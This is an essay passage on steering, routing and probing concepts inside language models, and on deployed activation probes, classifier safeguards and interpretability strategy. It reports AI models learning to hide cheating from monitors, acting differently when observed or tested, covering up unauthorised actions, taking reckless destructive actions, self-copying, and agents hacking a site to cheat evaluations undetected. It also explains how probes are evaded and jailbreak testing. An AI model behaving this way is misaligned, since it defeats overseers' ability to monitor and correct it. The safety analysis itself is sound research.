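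This isn't a fair test of filtering from the start of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The base had presumably already been trained on plenty of text about computer security. Even so, the remaining 81 percent suggests that much hacking skill comes with general programming skill, and no filter can remove that from a model that people buy to write code.

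### A poor fit for self-replication

The same problem is worse for self-replication, because it consists of ordinary computing tasks. A developer could discard every text about AI systems that copy themselves, and the model would still learn from technical manuals how to copy files, rent servers and start programs. If the developer discarded the manuals too, the model couldn't do ordinary work such as maintaining a website.

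Routing has trouble at the same point. Suppose a developer labels logs of models copying their own weights and routes them to a module. Absorption would probably draw the most closely related knowledge, server administration, into the module too, as it drew Oregon and Texas towards California. Deleting the module could then damage the model's ability to do ordinary administration work. If the general weights had learned server administration well enough by themselves, deleting the module would do little to prevent the model from copying itself.

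A model's knowledge of its own situation is a more promising target. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a forum post, lists knowledge that a developer might isolate, including details of the code and hardware that run the model, the organisation that built it, and its capabilities. Most users would never miss this knowledge. A model without it would have more trouble locating its weights or planning an escape from a particular data centre.

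But an agent can look such things up. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used information from their prompts, and an agent with access to a server can list its files and read its documentation. In Palisade Research's tests, the agent copied another company's model and needed no self-knowledge to do so. Isolating self-knowledge would therefore be most useful where the agent also has limited access to the machines around it.

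### Punishing the model for a thought

A developer with a good probe may be tempted to skip all this and train the model not to trigger the probe. The loss would be

loss = task loss + β · p(h)

where p(h) is the probe's reading on the activation h, and β sets the size of the penalty. Some researchers call using interpretability in training this way "the most forbidden technique".

They object because training can lower p(h) without removing the concept. Suppose that h = (3, 4) and the probe reads only the first number. Training could change the activation to (0, 5) and adjust the next layer to read the concept from the second number. The probe's reading falls to zero, the model can do everything it could before, and the developer loses a working detector. Because the probe is a formula applied to the activations, the training procedure can calculate which change to each weight lowers the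 reading fastest, so it doesn't have to find this solution by chance. If the concept also helps with the task, erasing it raises the first term of the loss, whereas moving it adds almost nothing to the loss.

Critics most often cite an OpenAI experiment that penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. The model learned to cheat without writing the plans down. The experiment monitored text rather than activations, but a probe gives training a more direct signal to exploit than a text monitor does.

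Cloud and colleagues observed a simpler version in a game on a five-by-five grid, where an agent could walk to a diamond or a ghost. They wanted it to choose diamonds, but in some episodes they could not see which one it reached, and the agent could tell which squares were observed. When they penalised it for the ghosts they saw, it learned to avoid observed ghosts and walk to nearby unobserved ones. They then used the same partial information to route the two behaviours to different parts of the network, and switched off the ghost part. The agent then went to diamonds even when it was unobserved. With 5 percent of squares observed, this method did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much observation.

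In a talk on the method, also called *Gradient Routing*, the speaker says that a penalty gives the model an incentive to keep the capability but hide it, so the researchers let the model learn it and control only where in the network it is learned. Fraser and Wielopolski defend anchoring in much the same way. Their loss never penalises the network for representing red, and only indicates where red should go if the network represents it.

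That is a good answer for the version that only attracts red to the reserved axis. It is less clear whether it holds for the version that allows clean deletion, because that version begins by pushing every colour, including red, off the axis. During that stage, the network has to represent red somewhere else. An autoencoder with five numbers in its middle layer has little room to keep a second copy of red when red moves back, but a language model has thousands of numbers at every layer and could keep one.

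Goodfire goes further and uses a probe as a training signal. In *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath describe training a model to make up fewer facts, using a reward from a probe that detects invented ones. They run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, because the model in training can't change the copy's activations by rearranging its own. They hope that honesty will therefore be easier to learn than evasion. McGrath's general principle is that training will get around any attempt to stop a model from learning what its loss rewards, so developers should change what the loss rewards instead.

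The frozen copy prevents the trick with (0, 5), but it also means the probe can react only to what the trained model writes, not to ideas the model represents without expressing. This suits invented facts, which appear in the text, much better than a hidden plan. Balsam and McGrath say that such techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. They argue for developing them anyway, because AI is advancing too fast to ignore any possible route to control.

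A more cautious developer can keep the probe out of the loss and use it only to check the model at intervals, discarding any version that fails. This puts far less pressure on the model to evade the probe, since the training procedure doesn't use the results to update the weights. But some pressure remains, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training and restarting until a model passes is also selecting for models whose dangerous concepts lie where the probe doesn't detect them.

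## What have AI companies put into use, and what do researchers now expect?

Most experiments on suppression used small open models that few people depend on. With the models they sell, the large AI companies usually only read the activations and pass suspicious requests to another safeguard. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a plan to go further by making a commercial model less useful on one subject without telling the user, possibly by steering the model's activations. It dropped the plan a day later.

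### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released a new model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 is open to the public and has extra safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or frontier AI development, and for distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). For most of these subjects, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

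Requests about frontier AI development were the exception. Under the card's original wording, Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective. The methods it mentioned were changing the prompt, adding steering vectors, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Anthropic has since rewritten that part of the card, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) copied the original wording onto his blog, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the same passage.

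The restricted subjects included pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training a model across many machines, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also affect customers who ignored the terms. The company worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It admitted it didn't know how serious this risk was.

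Lee and colleagues had tested this design, in which a detector switches on a steering vector, to produce refusals. Fable 5 would instead have kept answering, but less well.

Critics, including some safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, protested within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the covert loss of access appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined an assistant that helps with Alzheimer's research but becomes "a bit dumb" when the work involves AI.

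On June 10, the company told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson conceded that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The card's changelog dates the new text to June 11. In Claude's apps, a request that triggers the safeguard now goes to the latest Opus model, and the user is told which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to Claude are told why a request was blocked and can choose to have another model answer automatically. Anthropic also edited a passage to clarify that this safeguard no longer differed in nature from the others. It kept a section on model welfare (whether a model's treatment matters for the model's own sake) that discusses concerns about the first version.

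### What nobody outside Anthropic knows

Anthropic evidently thought it could recognise this subject in live traffic and weaken the answers with acceptable drawbacks. This is plausible because adding a vector takes almost no computing power and the company controls how it serves its models. But steering was only one of several methods on the list, and the published wording doesn't show that a steering vector ever changed a customer's answer. No public measurements show how much worse the answers became, how many relevant requests the detector missed, or whether answers to ordinary programming requests also got worse.

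Published experiments give some reason to doubt that a hidden limit would work. It has to weaken answers enough to slow an expert down while leaving them good enough that the expert doesn't notice. In Assogba and colleagues' tests, mild steering left much of the harm in place, and the strongest setting made Llama produce gibberish. Their goal was to stop harmful answers, and making good answers slightly worse could be easier, but a published test would be needed to show whether it is easier to do reliably and on one subject only.

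The estimate of 0.03 percent doesn't settle this either. It covers the requests that Anthropic meant to weaken as well as those it would have weakened by mistake, and the company gave no breakdown. The average also hides how heavily the limit could fall on particular customers. Suppose that all the affected requests came from exactly 0.1 percent of organisations, and that these organisations sent an average amount of traffic. The share of their requests affected would be

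0.03% / 0.1% = 30%

AI developers probably send far more requests than the average customer, which would lower this figure, but the limit could still have been a large part of some developers' experience of the model.

Secrecy has one advantage as a security measure. An attacker who gets a refusal knows that the wording failed and can try another. If the model gives a bad answer instead, the attacker may not realise there is a safeguard to get around. The visible fallback does not offer this protection.

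But secrecy also makes the safeguard's mistakes hard to find. Customers can complain about an unjustified refusal, but if they receive a subtly worse training script, they will probably blame the model or their own instructions. Anthropic would therefore have lost an important source of reports about false alarms. Outside researchers testing Fable 5's skill at AI engineering might also have measured the safeguard's effects and published the result as the model's ability.

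### Who draws the boundary

Few people object when a company refuses to help make nerve agents. A limit on frontier AI development is more contentious because it also protects the company's business, and Anthropic alone decided where its limit applied. Customers could learn about it only from a paragraph in a 319-page document. With a visible fallback, customers at least know to rephrase the request, appeal to the company or use another model.

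Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, argued that the restriction contradicted its own purpose. In posts that Willison reproduced, he proposed that a laboratory that has the best model and wants to slow AI down should stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then, by definition, not advance. Anthropic had instead kept its best model for its own research while limiting other people's research. Howard doesn't want a slowdown and would prefer to open up the research.

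His conclusion doesn't quite follow, because rivals with access to the best model could use it to build a better one, which would advance the frontier. The charge of inconsistency is harder to answer, because if help from Fable 5 speeds up AI development dangerously, so does Anthropic's own use of the model. The restriction then makes sense only to someone who trusts Anthropic more than its competitors.

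A company that can use steering to weaken a model's answers about weapons can do the same for other topics with new vectors, including topics that most people don't consider dangerous. Users may find it difficult to detect either use. Willison believed that Anthropic had never before announced a silent intervention of this kind, and outsiders could object to this one only because the company disclosed it.

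### Handing the request to something else

The visible version of the Fable 5 safeguard is closer to normal practice. When a classifier flags a request as suspicious, the system refuses, runs a check that uses more compute, or lets a weaker model answer. None of these steps changes the main model's activations.

Falling back to a weaker model makes false alarms less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. When the classifier triggers, the public also gets no more dangerous help than the weaker model would give. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers detect the subject and Opus 4.8 takes over. The company considers these safeguards extremely difficult to break, though not impossible.

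False alarms were a known problem at launch. Anthropic wrote that it had prioritised robustness and coverage to release the model sooner, and would improve the classifiers' precision afterwards. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, publicly called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". For biologists, Anthropic is setting up a programme that gives vetted users access to Mythos 5's abilities in biology.

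These safeguards protect only the model that Anthropic serves. Anthropic acknowledges in the card that a sophisticated and well-funded state could have a significant chance of obtaining the model's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it doesn't think such states are currently making this a priority. Anthropic has kept the two-tier arrangement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes another public model with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, along with a Mythos version of the same model.

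### A probe as the first check

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of a commercial system that reads activations. It describes a defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what the classifiers should block, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples.

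Anthropic's earlier classifiers judged the prompt and the answer separately. This was a weakness because an answer can look harmless to someone who hasn't seen the question. The new ones read both together and keep checking while the model writes. A full language model that did this for every conversation would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues put a linear probe in front of it. The probe reads the activations of the model it protects, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score crosses a threshold, a classifier based on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

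z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe needs little computation because the protected model has already produced the activations it reads. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

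Training the probe took more thought, because the labels apply to whole conversations while the probe has to give a reading at every token. Suppose that two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50 percent on the shared paragraph, since it sees that paragraph once with each label. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. Then they give each position t a weight in the loss that depends on its averaged score z_t:

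weight_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s), summed over all positions s

If a harmful conversation has scores of −3, −3 and 2 at three positions, the last position gets almost 99 percent of the weight. Training therefore barely penalises the probe for rating the opening as harmless. In a harmless conversation, the same rule puts most of the weight on the position the probe scores as most dangerous, so training penalises a confident false alarm heavily. This suits a system that cuts off the answer after a single alarm.

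The researchers tested the probe alone on about 7,000 conversations from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's defences. It beat a classifier based on a model about a third the size of Haiku 4.5 and did almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. About 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded when the probe read every layer, and more succeeded when it read fewer.

The probe and the classifier also worked better together than two classifiers did. Their scores on the test conversations were less closely correlated, which suggests they make different mistakes. This supports the idea that reading a model's activations adds something to reading its text. The researchers chose the best mixture for each pair on the same conversations they used to compare the pairs, which normally inflates the results. However, a plain average of the probe and the Haiku classifier did nearly as well.

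### Results under attack

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the testers' eight target questions about weapons, with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The table compares the four systems they tested and shows the computing power each used relative to the previous generation of classifiers.

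| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

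The reduction in computing power is large and convincing. The version with the probe needs about an eighth as much as the version with two classifiers, and about a fortieth as much as the single classifier.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system were as vulnerable as the version with two classifiers, its testers would find about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 48 percent chance of finding one or none. Even if it were no better than the previous generation, that chance would be about 12 percent. These calculations assume that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, although in practice testers learn as they go. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none of them found an attack that answered all eight questions in comparable detail. Skilled attackers can still evade monitors of this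 kind, and experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers.

The 0.05 percent figure is the share of all queries that the final system flagged for refusal on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. It includes queries that deserved refusal, so it is an upper limit on the rate of wrongful refusals. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier, so fewer than one in a hundred of those conversations ended in a refusal. If the probe alone triggered refusals at the same threshold, it would block about a hundred times as much traffic.

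Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05 percent refusal rate with the 0.38 percent Anthropic published for its first classifiers. Their own table lists 0.073 percent for the previous generation, which makes the improvement look much smaller. The two intermediate systems also refused slightly less than the final one. At a billion requests a day, as in the earlier base-rate example, 0.05 percent would still mean half a million refusals. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so the refusals probably wouldn't be spread evenly.

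These results also cover an easier kind of target than self-replication. Most customers never ask about weapons chemistry, so a system can flag the whole subject without affecting many of them.

### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes into its Gemini models as well. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that existing designs performed poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones.

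A simple probe can miss an attack in a long document. If 200 of a document's 100,000 tokens concern an attack, a probe that averages its readings over the document gives those tokens 0.2 percent of the weight. The team addressed this problem by designing probes that depend more on the strongest readings. Conversations with several turns and jailbreaks required more varied training examples as well as a better design.

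The DeepMind team arrived at a setup much like Anthropic's. Combining a cheap probe with a language model as a second classifier gave the best accuracy for the cost. The work informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini, which detect misuse but do not edit the model's concepts.

### Useful without being understood

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned away from full reverse-engineering toward what it calls "pragmatic interpretability". Smith and colleagues say they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own. They list obstacles such as the persistent error in sparse autoencoders and the way networks compensate for removed components. The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help if artificial general intelligence arrived in two to five years.

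Their favourite example is Anthropic's suppression of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, but it rose to roughly 8 percent when the researchers subtracted a steering vector. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and years of work on sparse autoencoders hadn't produced a better one. The method was useful even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

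Evaluators, though, have a much easier task than companies running a commercial safeguard, because they can examine the steered model's behaviour afterwards and discard results that look like side effects. A no-go zone would change answers that customers already rely on, with no such review. Even for evaluators, verifying that a change in behaviour really comes from reduced test awareness is a core difficulty, according to Smith and colleagues.

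The team also warns against trusting success on a benchmark. A lie detector that only recognises explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get an excellent score and still miss strategic deception. The team advises starting with the simplest methods, including prompting, probes and steering, and trying something more complicated only when those fail. In the Taboo experiment and several of the steering studies, a sentence in the prompt was surprisingly competitive, so a developer who follows this advice may end up without a no-go zone.

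In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, argues that working with a model's internals is valuable even when the purpose isn't interpretability. He gives the example of steering a model so that it doesn't detect that it is being tested, which he says other methods can't easily do.

### Nanda on guarantees

Nanda does not expect interpretability to deliver robust guarantees. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said models are too messy for anyone to understand enough of them to give such guarantees. According to a summary by Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

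If Nanda is right, Amodei's hope of systematically blocking all jailbreaks is unlikely to be fulfilled, because the block would have to work on every possible input. Even if a block stops a million test prompts, the next prompt may get through unless somebody understands why the block works. Developers could still build a block that rarely fails, and another safeguard may catch the failures.

Nanda is fairly optimistic about that more limited goal. He calls himself "a big convert to probes", a simple and boring technique that works, and wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. He also thinks early systems might help researchers become more confident about the next generation, if researchers can be fairly sure the early systems aren't sabotaging them. He says this might not work, but he doesn't consider it doomed.

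### A critic who builds interventions

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are harsher about mechanistic interpretability in their AI Frontiers essay. They compare neural networks to complex systems such as the weather, in which knowing the parts doesn't give anyone a simple account of the whole. A model can take up a terabyte, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out nearly all of it. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down, looking for patterns across the whole network that correspond to concepts and using those patterns to control behaviour.

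So their argument is mainly against explaining models neuron by neuron, and much less against intervening in them. Hendrycks also co-wrote the papers that introduced RMU and circuit breakers, two methods that are among the closest anyone has come to training a no-go zone into a model. A reader could accept the whole essay and still think developers should try to block dangerous concepts.

But the later history of RMU is a good argument for the research that the essay criticises. Someone who looked only at its test scores could have concluded that the knowledge was gone, and it took a study of individual neurons to explain how such methods hide it. A developer can suppress a concept without understanding the mechanism, but will have trouble predicting what brings it back.

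### Anthropic's team now wants to monitor and investigate

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team was the best-known advocate of the ambitious programme. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now favours work that is likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research into how models think and generalise, and it doesn't list blocking concepts as a priority.

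One reason is that AI models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, so monitoring them may require examining their internal processing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The other reason is a series of incidents, which Lindsey says include cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts by models to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic needs to find out what a model represented when it acted and which parts of its situation influenced the decision, and then explain this to the public.

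A team with these goals has a reason to be wary of suppression, because subtracting the representation of deception whenever it appears leaves less for a monitor to detect and less for an investigator to examine afterwards. Developers could preserve some of the evidence by recording the activations just before changing them, but everything the model computed later would reflect the intervention as well as the model's own tendencies.

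The Fable 5 system card reports that its underlying model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal. According to Anthropic, interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware that these actions are transgressive while it takes them. If that awareness reliably shows up in the activations, a monitoring probe could use it to pause an agent and ask a person for approval. This could also help catch self-replication, except when a model wrongly represents the action as authorised.

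### The optimists' case

Optimists can point out that much of this evidence is new and that some of the pessimism predates it. Cammarata's argument that individual neurons are mostly readable appeared in October 2026, more than a year after Nanda's interview. If the argument holds up, the parts of a model are easier to interpret than researchers thought when they lowered their ambitions, and what they learned from sparse autoencoders may apply more to that tool than to neural networks.

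New tools also produce results on commercial models rather than toy models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their written descriptions of activations became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tried, from the small Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. The descriptions were readable even though the researchers did not train them to be.

Goodfire argues for acting on such signals while a model runs. Its work on reward hacking opens with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to learn how to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught. Goodfire reports that its probes for this behaviour are efficient enough to use at scale. The company sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the claim fits what Anthropic and Google DeepMind found when they built probes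 for their own products.

Detection has gone from research papers to commercial use in a few years, but this doesn't establish that suppression could follow once researchers find better places to intervene. A second classifier can overrule a probe's mistake before the user notices anything, and Anthropic's system depends on this for the great majority of the conversations its probe flags. A steering vector changes the answer itself, so its mistakes are already part of what the user sees. Developers could steer only after a second check has confirmed the alarm, but by then they could also refuse or switch models, and they would need evidence that steering works better than either. Nobody has yet published a test of a steering safeguard on a commercial model that counts attacks and false alarms as carefully as Anthropic did for its classifiers.
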